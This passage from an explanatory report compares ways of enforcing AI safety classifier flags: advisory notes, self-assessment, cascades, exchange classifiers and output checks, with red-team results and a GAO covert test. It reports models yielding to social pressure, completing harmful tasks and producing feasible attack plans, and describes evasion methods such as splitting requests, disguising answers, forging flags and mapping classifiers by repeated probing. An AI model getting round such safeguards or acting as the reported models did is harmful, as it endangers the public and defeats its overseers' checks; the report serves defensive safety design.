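Only the reductions for MAI Code and Gemma were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.035 and 0.036. These two models also started with the highest unsafe rates. Even for them, the evidence is weak, because Khan and colleagues ran each combination once and made 18 such comparisons. About one in 20 would reach significance by chance.

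The flags appear to have contributed little. Enmo's patterns flagged 38.7% of the attack prompts, and the models handled these no more safely than the unflagged ones. The flagged attacks may have been harder to resist, since the two groups differed in content. But Khan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the general safety prompt and spotlighting, not to the patterns. They did not test Enmo without the output rule, so the rule's contribution is unknown. The rule relies on the same risk score, so it offers little protection against attacks that the patterns miss.

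Enmo's advice could also make a model less safe. When the patterns found nothing, Enmo sent the model a note reporting no harm signal and advising it to complete the task, so an attacker who evaded the patterns also got a favourable note to the model. The patterns flagged only 4 of 25 harmful tasks for agents. When the researchers disguised the wording of the attacks, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 16% of the harmful tasks with Enmo and none without it, while MAI Code completed 28% with Enmo and 12% without.

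Rewording the note so that it no longer implied the request was safe lowered the rates to 0% and 8%. However, the four models tested then refused harmless tool tasks more often, by 4 to 28 percentage points. All these rates are rough, because one task changes a model's score by 4 points.

Removing text from the prompt also had risks. In an earlier redesign, requests with no detected risk got a much shorter safety prompt. GPT-5.3-Codex then gave six harmful replies on agent tasks that it had refused with the full prompt, including a request to post a fabricated exposé of a company. The full prompt had protected against harms that the patterns could not detect. Designers of an advisory system therefore need to decide what the model receives when there is no flag, and test that as carefully as the warnings.

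### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Anthropic has evidence that the model generating the replies can also judge the conversation well. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude rates its own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking for a safety assessment. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

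With the false alarm rate held at 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those marked high priority. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which can be wrong. But Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

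The Chinese news article *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (凤凰网, 2026) also reports that self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computation needed to run the model, because Claude has already processed the conversation. In a test of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false alarm rate. This supports the advisory position because it suggests that the generating model's judgement will improve as companies adopt more capable models.

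However, a model that receives a flag before answering has a different task. Anthropic trained Claude specifically to write these assessments, using examples from a stronger model that had the full safety rules. Claude also writes them after the reply, when it no longer has to decide how to help the user. Self-assessment does not block anything, so the user already has the answer even if Claude correctly rates the conversation as dangerous. Anthropic groups the flags by organisation each night and passes the most worrying accounts to its safety team.

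According to 凤凰网, Anthropic tested self-assessment as a way to block attacks in real time, but it reduced their success rate only from 79% to 54%. Attackers could tell immediately which wording had triggered the block and try something else.

Using one model both to reply and to assess risk has another drawback. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that small moderation models lack the depth to judge context but are isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate. Self-assessment relies on Claude recognising, after it replies, a deception that has just worked on it. This problem is more immediate with an advisory flag, because the model weighs the warning while it is still reading the attacker's argument.

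A model can also recognise harm and go ahead anyway. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, calls this a gap between safety awareness and execution. It tested safety prompts, changes to the model's internal activity, and an external detector. All three reduced misuse, which the study attributes to reviving safety awareness that the agents had suppressed during the task. This supports advisory flags, since a timely warning might do the same. But prompts alone were not enough for the open-source models, and the external detector offered the best balance of cost, applicability and performance.

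### How models lose their caution under pressure

Omar and colleagues, in *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, tested how models respond to pressure to make unsafe medical decisions. They gave 20 models about 10 million clinical scenarios, some neutral and others with the kind of social pressure psychologists use in obedience experiments, such as an order from an authority, a threat, or an offer to take responsibility. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, summarise the result as an increase in harmful decisions from 9.6% to 16% under pressure.

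Omar and colleagues report in their abstract that harmful decisions made up 16.6% of outputs without a short safety reminder and 10.1% with one. This difference of 6.5 percentage points is the effect of the reminder, not of pressure in the prompts. The abstract also reports that neutral prompts produced the fewest harmful decisions, and that appeals to authority and offers to take responsibility produced the most.

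The reminder told the model to verify or escalate unsafe instructions, so it resembled an advisory flag. Its effect was largest in cases based on real hospital discharge recommendations, where harmful decisions fell from 46.6% to 24.5%. Advice can therefore change what a model does, but nearly a quarter of the decisions in those cases remained harmful, and the types of pressure that worked best without the reminder also worked best with it.

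In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients tried to persuade 20 models to order unnecessary scans or prescribe opioids, among other requests. Individual models gave in during 0% to 100% of encounters. On average, the models agreed to 38.8% of the imaging requests and 25.0% of the opioid requests. A model's general capability poorly predicted how well it resisted. This makes the self-assessment result less encouraging, because a more capable model may be better at recognising misuse without being better at refusing a persistent user. A company would have to measure resistance separately.

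In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that, in medical conversations lasting several turns, all the models were easier to persuade on clear multiple-choice questions than on ambiguous diagnostic cases. One might have expected the reverse, since the right answer is less certain in ambiguous cases.

Advisory flags depend on a model being open to influence, so making it less open would not be a complete solution. *Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) found that what doctors tell a model can move it toward either kind of decision. A company using advisory flags needs a model that gives weight to the guard's note but not to a user's bad argument against it.

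Fixed checks outside the model do not have this difficulty. Wu and colleagues put rule-based checks around Llama 3.1 70B and withheld answers that they could not verify as safe. When the researchers added pressure from authority to 2,935 clinical scenarios, none of the delivered answers violated the rules, partly because the checks enforced the same rules that the researchers used to count violations. In a separate review of 30 answers that had passed the checks, a physician rated five as potentially harmful because of mistakes in clinical reasoning. The checks were therefore no substitute for the judgement that advocates of advisory flags want from the model.

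### When a right to overrule pays

Whether to let the model overrule flags depends on how well it separates false alarms from correct flags, and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a classifier flags F harmless requests and T harmful ones, and the generating model overrules a share *a* of the false alarms and a share *m* of the correct flags. Compared with a binding flag, letting the model decide avoids aF false refusals but lets through mT harmful requests.

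If a missed harm costs R times as much as a false refusal, the right to overrule pays when

R × mT < aF, which is the same as R < (F/T) × (a/m).

F/T is the number of false alarms per correct flag. The ratio a/m measures how many times as likely the model is to overrule a false alarm as a correct flag.

In the earlier example of 100,000 requests, one classifier produced 999 false alarms and 90 correct flags. If the model overrules 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the correct flags, it avoids about 899 false refusals and lets through 9 harmful requests. The company gains unless letting through a harmful request is more than about 100 times as bad as a false refusal.

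Attackers can change this by making the model overrule more correct flags. The table shows the effect if the model still overrules 90% of false alarms. It also compares advisory flags with having no flag, which is the best option when missed harms do little damage.

| Correct flags overruled | Harmful requests let through, of 90 | A binding flag is better if R is above | No flag is better if R is below |
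|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 45 | 20.0 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 72 | 12.5 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 81 | 11.1 | 11.1 |

If the model overrules 10% of correct flags, its judgement is useful for harms that are between slightly worse and about 100 times worse than a false refusal. At 80%, it is useful only for harms between 5.6 and 12.5 times worse. At 90%, the model overrules correct flags as often as false alarms, so its decisions don't help distinguish the two and aren't useful for any level of harm.

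Repeated attempts alone could produce the 80% figure. If a model overrules a correct flag 10% of the time and an attacker makes 15 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may need fewer.

As a rough comparison, attack success in the live test of self-assessment fell from 79% to 54%, so about 68% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded still did. If a generating model overruled correct flags at that rate, the break-even would be about 15.

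The quality of the classifier matters as much. At GuardAdvisor's measured rates, the same 100,000 requests would produce about 4,900 false alarms and 86 correct flags, a ratio of about 57 to one. A model that overrules 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the correct flags would then be worth having unless a missed harm was more than about 515 times as bad as a false refusal. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 90%, that threshold would be only about 10 times. Letting the model overrule flags is therefore most valuable when the classifier is crude, or when a company has deliberately set it to flag many harmless requests.

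Helping with a weapon could do far more harm than 100 false refusals, so a binding flag makes sense for weapons requests even if the model is usually right. The paracetamol question is harder because a false refusal can also do harm, for example if a parent who gets no answer guesses the dose.

These calculations require a company to know how often its model overrules both kinds of flag. It has to measure this on requests the classifier has flagged, since general accuracy can be misleading. Harmless requests that confuse the classifier may confuse the generating model too, and the harmful requests that matter most come from people trying to mislead it.

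### Forging, disputing and mapping a flag

A flag in the prompt is text, so a user may be able to imitate it. Huang and colleagues' formula puts the guard's note before the user's message, but the template they used puts it afterwards, following a plain sentence that introduces the guard model's suggestions. A user could write a similar sentence with a more favourable verdict. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the generating model can tell a real note from a forged one.

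A company can make forgery harder by placing the flag among its own instructions, where users cannot write, as Khan and colleagues did with Enmo's guidance. Spotlighting, which also depends on the model telling sources of text apart, stopped every planted instruction in their test of six models. But those attacks came from a fixed public collection and did not adapt to the defence.

Even a genuine note can carry an attacker's influence, because the guard writes its explanation after reading the attacker's text. A cleverly worded message might lead the guard to write a reassuring explanation, or to repeat part of the message in a place that the generating model trusts. A bare label is safer than an explanation, for the same reason that FIDES can accept yes-or-no answers about untrusted text. But the explanation is supposed to help the generating model decide better than the classifier.

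Users can dispute a flag without seeing it. If the model's answer is unusually cautious or mentions a safety concern, the user can claim a good reason for the request. Some of these claims will be true, although the model usually cannot check them. Accepting the true ones is one of the benefits of letting the model decide.

An attacker can also learn what the classifier flags by sending variations of a request and recording which ones trigger a warning. Hard gates have this problem too, perhaps to a greater degree, because a standard refusal is easy to recognise. An advisory flag is harder to detect if it only makes the answer more careful, but if the model repeats the guard's explanation, the attacker also learns why the classifier flagged the request. Anthropic avoids this by keeping Claude's self-assessments hidden from users and out of the later conversation. Attackers then have no immediate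 response to learn from, but the flag also comes too late to change the answer.

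## The case for letting a later, better-informed check decide

Supporters of this position agree with advocates of binding flags that the generating model should not be able to overrule a flag, but they would let a separate check clear it. In the pharmacy example, a passage in the leaflet had raised the risk level, so the one-way rule withheld a reply that gave the safe dose and a helpline number. A later check that read both the question and the reply could have released it.

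The main argument is that the later check has more information, because it can read what the model wrote. An attacker can try to mislead this check too, since it reads text the attacker has influenced. But it only returns a verdict and does not also have to help the user.

### What each check can miss

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how well a prompt predicts harm in the answer. They gave about 6,000 prompts, roughly half of them labelled malicious, to seven open-weight models, and used another language model to label whether each of the 41,944 answers complied with a malicious request. The prompt's label matched the answer's label only 50.46% of the time, which is barely better than chance after accounting for how rare harmful answers were.

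Most mismatches were safe answers to prompts labelled malicious. Only 509 prompts, or 8.5%, drew a harmful answer from at least one of the seven models, and 18 drew one from all seven. An input check therefore has to recognise a bad request and also predict how a particular model will respond to it.

The 50% figure probably overstates the problem. In some of the source collections, "malicious" meant an attempt to plant instructions, not a request for harmful content. Blocking a request also makes little difference to the user if the model would have refused it anyway.

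Mishra and colleagues provide more direct evidence from five classifiers they trained. For four of the five, 46% to 49% of flags were correct when the classifier received only the prompt, compared with 58% to 64% when it also received the answer. All five were trained on prompts together with answers, so a classifier trained on prompts alone might have done better without the answer than these did.

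An answer can be just as hard to judge without its question. "No more than eight tablets in 24 hours" is ordinary advice, but it could be dangerous after a message about suicide. The checks on the question and the answer can also disagree when both are right. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a guard for model responses, gives the example of a harmful request for arson techniques that receives a safe response, such as a refusal or an explanation of fire investigation. HaloGuard uses the same written policies for inputs and outputs, so a company can compare the two verdicts on an exchange and audit the disagreements.

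A later position does not improve every guard. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested the guard model WildGuard on both inputs and outputs. As an input guard, it reduced attack success by 79.9% and lowered a measure of answer quality on ordinary requests by 9.6%. As an output guard, it lowered that measure by only 6.8%, but it also reduced attack success by only 70.8%.

*PGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, compares guard models' false alarms on harmless questions and answers chosen to look risky. Qwen3Guard-Gen wrongly flagged 10.3% of the questions but only 1.6% of the answers. PolyGuard's rate rose from 6.3% on questions to 11.4% on answers. The answer contains useful information, but a guard model benefits from it only if it classifies answers accurately.

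### From two classifiers to one that reads the exchange

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have moved towards this approach. They are trained on synthetic examples that follow a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is harmful. In the 2025 system, one classifier read the user's message and another read only the answer. The system refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to the computation needed to run the model.

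*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successors to the earlier system, which guard against the model helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Further testing had shown that attackers could break up a request so that it looked harmless to the input classifier. They could also get the model to disguise an answer so that its meaning was clear only to someone who had seen the question.

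Attacks like these tend to make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two that broke up the request and disguised the answer, though neither disguise depended on the question. On difficult science questions, one attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 49%, and the other lowered it to 32%. The large difference worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

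Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which first assesses the user's message alone. As the model writes, the classifier checks each new batch of tokens in the context of the message and the answer so far, and it can stop the answer partway through. A request that looked harmless at first may become recognisable as harmful once the model starts answering it.

The new classifier needed no special training, since the existing input classifier worked well in this role. But it was larger than the old output classifier and had to read every answer, so the safeguards cost about 50% more to run.

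### When a flag escalates

The next version reduced the computation needed by using a *cascade*, in which each check passes only some cases to the next. A small classifier reads every exchange and flags about 10% of traffic. Flagged exchanges go to a larger classifier, which uses about three times as much computation and decides whether to refuse. Because a false alarm at the first stage only adds some computation, Anthropic could set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks from its own testing.

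The exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as the cascade. Escalation accounts for only part of the saving, because updating the larger classifier had already cut its compute use to a third.

In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a simple formula that computes a risk score from the generating model's internal activity. The model has already produced this activity while writing, so the probe costs almost nothing. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The system then combines both scores:

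final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The second check therefore cannot clear a flag by itself, and a strong first flag is harder to clear than a weak one. If the cut-off were zero and the probe gave a score of +2, the answer would be released only if the classifier's score were below about −2.4.

Combining the scores also helps because the two checks make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack testing, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with those of one external classifier stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two external classifiers, even though it used less compute.

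The probe reads the generating model's activity, but Anthropic trains the probe separately, and the model cannot overrule its score. It is harder to know whether an attacker could influence both the answer and the activity behind it, and only testing can address that.

### What the red team found

Anthropic paid outside testers to search each version for a *universal jailbreak*, a strategy that gets around the safeguards for most questions in a domain. Testers received eight questions about weapons, and a language model graded the answers against a list of details from an unguarded model's answer. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions was a "high-risk vulnerability".

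| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Production traffic refused | Cost relative to the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output pair | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

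Four attacks on the pair got answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail, after an average of 27 hours' work. One attack on the exchange classifier achieved this, after 100 hours. No attack in the paid programme achieved it against the cascade or the final system, which testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking. However, expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

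The results favour reading the whole exchange, but the counts are small. If the pair and the exchange classifier were equally hard to break, chance would produce a result at least this good for the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the pair. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. Even this calculation assumes that queries are independent, but testers build on their earlier attempts.

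The tests also differed in more than the classifiers. The pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and cascade guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change of model mattered much, since earlier work had found that a system's robustness depends largely on its classifiers. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave testers sample questions with their grading lists.

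The size of two headline improvements depends on the baseline. The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but about 29 times less than the pair. It flagged 0.05% of traffic in a month-long trial on live requests, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system. But Anthropic's rebuilt version of the pair refused only 0.073%, so most of the reduction came before the exchange classifier or the cascade was introduced. The final system refused slightly more traffic than either the exchange classifier or the cascade.

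### Deciding which cases to escalate

Anthropic escalates whatever the first stage finds suspicious. Google DeepMind tested a design that escalates only uncertain cases. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used a probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

| Probe score | What the system does |
|---|---|
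| τ₁ or lower | Treats the request as harmless |
| Between τ₁ and τ₂ | Asks a larger language model to decide |
| τ₂ or higher | Treats the request as an attack |

A very high score is therefore binding without review by the larger model, which gives a second opinion on moderate scores.

The best setting sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower error rate than using Flash for every case, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. Sending more cases to Flash made the results worse, which suggests that it was better to keep the probe's most confident verdicts. The margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped, so the ranking of the designs is uncertain.

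In their error measure, Kramár and colleagues chose to weight false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and Flash missed 21%. The second check used a more capable model, but it had no answer to evaluate because the study tested only checks on inputs. The findings informed Google's use of probes in its public Gemini products.

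GuardChain, the chain of three filters in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, also escalates cases near the decision boundary. Its first filter looks for fixed patterns. The second is a classifier that needs little compute and uses word and character frequencies to give each input a score from 0 to 1. Inputs that score between 0.35 and 0.65 go to the third filter, a small neural network called Mamba-130M.

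The case for this chain is that lightweight classifiers and neural networks make different mistakes. On attacks from familiar sources, only 23% of the errors made by Mamba and one of the lightweight classifiers overlapped. But a second model can correct the first one's mistakes only if it receives them. On the same attacks, the full chain had an F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, of 0.911. That was lower than the score of either its lightweight classifier alone (0.968) or Mamba alone (0.960). Only 1.9% of requests reached Mamba, so it had little opportunity to correct the classifier's mistakes.

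The problem was much worse with attacks from unfamiliar sources. The lightweight classifier gives almost no weight to words absent from its training data, so it tends to rate an unfamiliar attack as harmless instead of uncertain. It confidently passed 72% of these attacks. The full chain caught 40% of them, while Mamba alone caught 97.5%.

Widening the range of scores that counted as uncertain helped, but most of the attacks still never reached Mamba. A classifier can give a request a low score because it matches patterns learned from harmless requests, or because it matches no learned pattern. A cascade that treats both cases alike will be weakest against new attacks.

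### Checking an answer as the model writes it

When an answer streams to the user, a check that waits for the end comes too late. Alibaba's paper introduces PGuard, a guard that tries to decide earlier. Like Anthropic's probe, it computes risk scores from the generating model's internal activity. It judges the question before the model writes its first word, then continues to score the answer as the model writes. The company using PGuard decides whether a flag interrupts the answer, steers it or only produces a report.

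Of the unsafe answers that PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of the text and 92.3% within the first 20%. If each answer were 600 words long and stopped when flagged, most would end within 60 words. But users would already have seen at least 120 words of about one in 13, enough for a substantial part of a set of instructions.

The test also assumed a new score after every token. PGuard can save computation by producing a score only once every ten tokens, which can delay a flag by up to nine more tokens.

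A classifier can flag an answer before the harmful part appears, because the opening words often show whether the model is refusing or complying, as Mishra and colleagues point out. After reading 30% of the answer, their classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full performance at separating harmful answers from safe ones. Early flagging is useful for stopping an answer before the dangerous detail, but it works less well if the answer begins harmlessly and becomes harmful later.

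Such answers also make it hard to train a streaming check. Suppose two answers start with the same harmless paragraph, and then one becomes dangerous. If each training label covers a whole answer, ordinary training teaches the check to rate that paragraph 50% likely to be harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this in two steps. They first averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd word could not trigger a flag. They then weighted each position *t* in the training text by

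wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄),

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score at that position and the sum covers all positions in the answer. Passages that the probe considers harmful get most of the weight, so training does not punish it for a low score on the shared opening. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer gets a heavy penalty, which is appropriate because one flag blocks everything that follows. Both steps made the probe better at stopping attacks, and it did best with the two together.

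### The cases a first stage never passes on

Advocates of binding flags object that a later check in a cascade can remove detections but never add any, so the cascade cannot catch more harmful requests than its first stage does, however good the second check is. In PGuard's own test, sending its flags to a separate reasoning model for review raised the overall score on jailbreak prompts from 95.16 to 96.72. All of the gain came from removing false alarms, because detection was "capped by the first tier".

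Defenders of cascades reply that d₁ need not stay the same. A company that refuses every flagged request has to keep the threshold for flagging high, or it will turn away too many harmless users. If a flag only sends the request to a later check, the company can lower the threshold and catch more harmful requests.

In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. Suppose a classifier that uses little compute can be set to catch either 80% of harmful requests with a 1% false alarm rate or 98% with a 10% false alarm rate. A second check confirms 92% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones.

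| Design | Harmful requests stopped, of 100 | Harmless requests refused, of 99,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict first stage, flag binds | 80 | 999 |
| Loose first stage, flag binds | 98 | 9,990 |
| Loose first stage, second check decides | 90 | 500 |

The cascade does better than the strict binding flag on both counts, even though its second check wrongly clears 8 harmful requests. If those 8 could cause a catastrophe, a company might still prefer to refuse nearly 10,000 harmless requests.

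The example assumes that lowering the threshold brings in most of the missed attacks. Anthropic's results are consistent with this, since testers found vulnerabilities in the cascade at almost exactly the same rate as in the full exchange classifier. The first stage of Anthropic's cascade also keeps reading as the model writes, so a request that passes at first can still trigger escalation later. GuardChain and the Gemini cascade judge only the input, so they can't escalate a request after the model starts writing.

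*CT0* (2026), which describes a cybersecurity model of the same name, reports a less favourable comparison. When the slower second stage read everything, it caught 289 of 300 harmful requests and wrongly flagged 30 of 210 harmless ones. The cascade did slightly worse, catching 279 and wrongly flagging 32, but its second stage had to read only 129 of the 510 requests. That reduction in work was the cascade's advantage here, and a company able to run the second stage on everything would have got better results without the cascade.

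Anthropic's final system adds the first stage's score to the second's. This reduces wrongful clearances but cannot catch an attack that the first stage never escalated. To catch those, the first stage's threshold must be low enough to escalate attacks nobody has seen before, and a company can only estimate that threshold from the attacks it already has. Such an estimate can be badly wrong, as GuardChain's 72% shows.

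Another way to avoid the cap is to run several guards on everything and let any of them block. Luo and Han tested two input guards followed by two output guards on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The combination reduced attack success by 92.3% and 96.1%, respectively. It also rejected 8.0% and 7.2% of 250 harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones, none of which the models had rejected without the guards. A company whose users rarely ask such questions might accept that error rate, but it would be a bigger problem for a pharmacy's chatbot, which would receive them every day.

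## Does a flag help if nothing enforces it?

In their tests of SAFESHIELD, Zhou and colleagues changed only whether the system acted on its checks. This gives unusually direct evidence on enforcement, because most of the experiments so far changed the checks themselves, by adding one, moving it or adjusting its threshold.

SAFESHIELD guards Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model that a company can run on its own hardware. It organises existing kinds of detector around four decisions: whether a request may enter the system (*admission*), how to handle it (*routing*), whether the retrieved documents are good enough to use (*evidence*), and whether the user may have the answer (*release*). The release decision is made separately, so it can block the answer to a request that passed every earlier step. A flag at admission is binding because a rejected request never reaches the release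 check, which therefore cannot reverse the rejection.

### Enforcing a verdict or only recording it

Zhou and colleagues ran 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from a public Anthropic collection through two versions of the system. Both used the same admission checks, but one stopped processing a request after a rejection, while the other recorded the rejection and continued. The researchers switched off two output checks for unreliable or unsupported answers but kept those for harmful content.

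| | Rejection enforced | Rejection only recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests intercepted, of 200 | 163 (81.5%) | 108 (54.0%) |
| Harmless requests refused, of 200 | 20 (10.0%) | 19 (9.5%) |

Enforcement stopped 55 more harmful requests and refused one more harmless one.

Both versions received the same 400 prompts, so their results can also be compared prompt by prompt. On 330 prompts, the two versions were both right or both wrong. On the other 70, the version that enforced rejections was right 62 times and the other version 8 times. If enforcement made no difference, each version would be equally likely to be the right one on any of those 70 prompts, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be less than one in 50 billion.

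Not all 70 differences came from enforcement. The enforcing version should block everything the other version blocks, plus some additional requests, which would have produced a split of 55 to 1. The seven extra prompts on each side presumably reflect variation in the language model's answers between runs, and they cancel out in the overall result.

Even when the system ignored its admission verdicts, it stopped more than half of the harmful requests, presumably because the generating model refused some and the remaining output checks caught others. How much protection a company loses by not enforcing a flag depends on the safeguards that come after it.

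Those later steps may also explain why enforcement added so few refusals of harmless prompts. In another test on the same prompts, the model without any safeguards refused 3 of the 200 harmless ones, so most of the 19 refusals in the recording version probably came from the output checks. If the admission checks raise false alarms on largely the same prompts, enforcing them adds few new refusals. Enforcement might add more for a company without those output checks.

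That other test also produced an odd result. The unguarded model refused 69% of the harmful prompts, while SAFESHIELD intercepted only 54% when it ignored its admission verdicts, even though adding output checks should not lower the figure. Zhou and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the two tests used different configurations, and other parts of the system may make the model more likely to answer. The gap between the two versions of SAFESHIELD is therefore better evidence than either rate alone.

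The equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts also understate how many harmless requests enforcement would refuse in practice for each harmful one it stops. In the earlier example of 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, enforcement at the same rates would stop about 27 more harmful requests and refuse about 500 more harmless ones, or roughly 18 false refusals for each harmful request stopped. This estimate depends on a single extra refusal among 200 prompts, so the true number of false refusals could be close to zero or several times higher.

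The experiment compared a binding flag with a flag that went into a log. Zhou and colleagues do not describe passing the verdict to the generating model, so the experiment did not test advisory flags. A warning in the prompt might have recovered some of the 55 requests, but the model might have ignored it for others.

### Which checks did the work

In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues removed whole checks from SAFESHIELD and ran it on 400 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

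| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded, of 400 | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1 | 297 ms |
| No input check | 27 | 4,008 ms |
| No output check | 1 | 286 ms |
| Neither check | 66 | 2,436 ms |
| Model alone | 63 | 2,465 ms |

The output check worked as a backup to the input check. When the input check was missing, the output check reduced successful attacks from 66 to 27. Removing the output check made no difference while the input check was in place, so a company that tested it only by switching it off in an otherwise intact pipeline would have missed its value.

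The full system was also more than ten times as fast as the version without an input check, because most of the harmful requests never reached the language model. On ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are rare, rejecting them early would save very little time.

The input check did less well on Zhou and colleagues' own set of 600 scenarios, where SAFESHIELD correctly handled 195 of 240 harmful or adversarial requests. It did worse on the scenarios testing output safety, with 84 correct out of 120. Many of those required a judgement about what is acceptable, such as whether a comparison between social groups was demeaning, and contained nothing that a filter could easily recognise as harmful.

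SAFESHIELD's list of harmless patterns also leaves a gap in enforcement, because the system admits any message that matches the list, even if its other detectors would flag it. The list is meant to reduce unnecessary blocking, but its position in the pipeline lets a crude pattern override more capable detectors. The release check can still stop the answer, although the HarmBench results suggest that it catches much less than the input check.

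A designer could keep the list and give it less power, as in Enmo, where harmless phrases count only if there are no signs of a jailbreak. SAFESHIELD's experiments do not isolate the effect of its list, so it is unclear how many harmful requests got through because of it.

### What a later check needs to know

Zhou and colleagues' other test of coordination concerned information rather than verdicts. SAFESHIELD answered 200 questions using retrieved passages. Before releasing each answer, it used the same small model to check whether the passages supported the answer. A second version still used the retrieved passages to write the answer but withheld them from the release check.

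Without the passages, the check was much less useful in this test, but not more dangerous. The accuracy of the release decision fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, or from 192 correct decisions to 139. The check blocked 68 answers instead of 11, so most of the new mistakes were good answers that it refused to release. Among the answers it did release and could compare with evidence, the share faithful to the passages hardly changed, at 95.8% with the passages and 95.5% without.

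This matters for the argument that a later check should decide, because that check has more information only if the designers pass it on. They can do so without binding it to earlier conclusions. In the pharmacy example, they could give the release check the customer's question, the leaflet and the router's note about self-harm, and still let it assess independently whether the reply is safe. The experiment supports passing on the leaflet, but it did not test passing on the note, which might improve the decision or bias it toward the router's conclusion.

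These results come from one small model, and SAFESHIELD's designers also designed the tests. A stronger model might refuse more of the requests that the admission check rejects, so enforcement would add less. The experiments also used single requests, whereas chatbot users can reply to a refusal and try again.

### Four chatbots under covert test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report dated October 2026 and released in November, found that all four produced feasible information for planning an attack. GAO checked the plans through its own research and expert interviews. The information was not new, but each chatbot assembled it in less than 12 hours instead of weeks or months.

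Every platform's safeguards at some point denied requests, removed information or suspended accounts, so the companies were enforcing at least some of their flags. But blocking individual requests did not keep GAO from getting around the safeguards with common techniques.

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) includes one company's account of more than 300 prompts that GAO submitted. About a third of the responses were harmless answers, another third (roughly 100) were refusals, and others steered the user towards something less harmful. But GAO's Kevin Walsh pointed out that the investigators still got the information they wanted. A company that measures its safeguards by the share of harmful prompts refused could record success on most prompts in a series even if the user eventually got the harmful information.

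The tests cannot rank the companies because GAO gave each platform only one scenario and did not disclose which scenario each received. FedScoop reports that Anthropic objected to the comparison between models and that all four companies told GAO their products had improved since the tests.

GAO also withheld its prompts for safety reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the successful requests raised flags that a later step did not enforce or raised no flags. A company would need to fix its enforcement in the first case and its classifiers in the second.

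### Raine v. OpenAI

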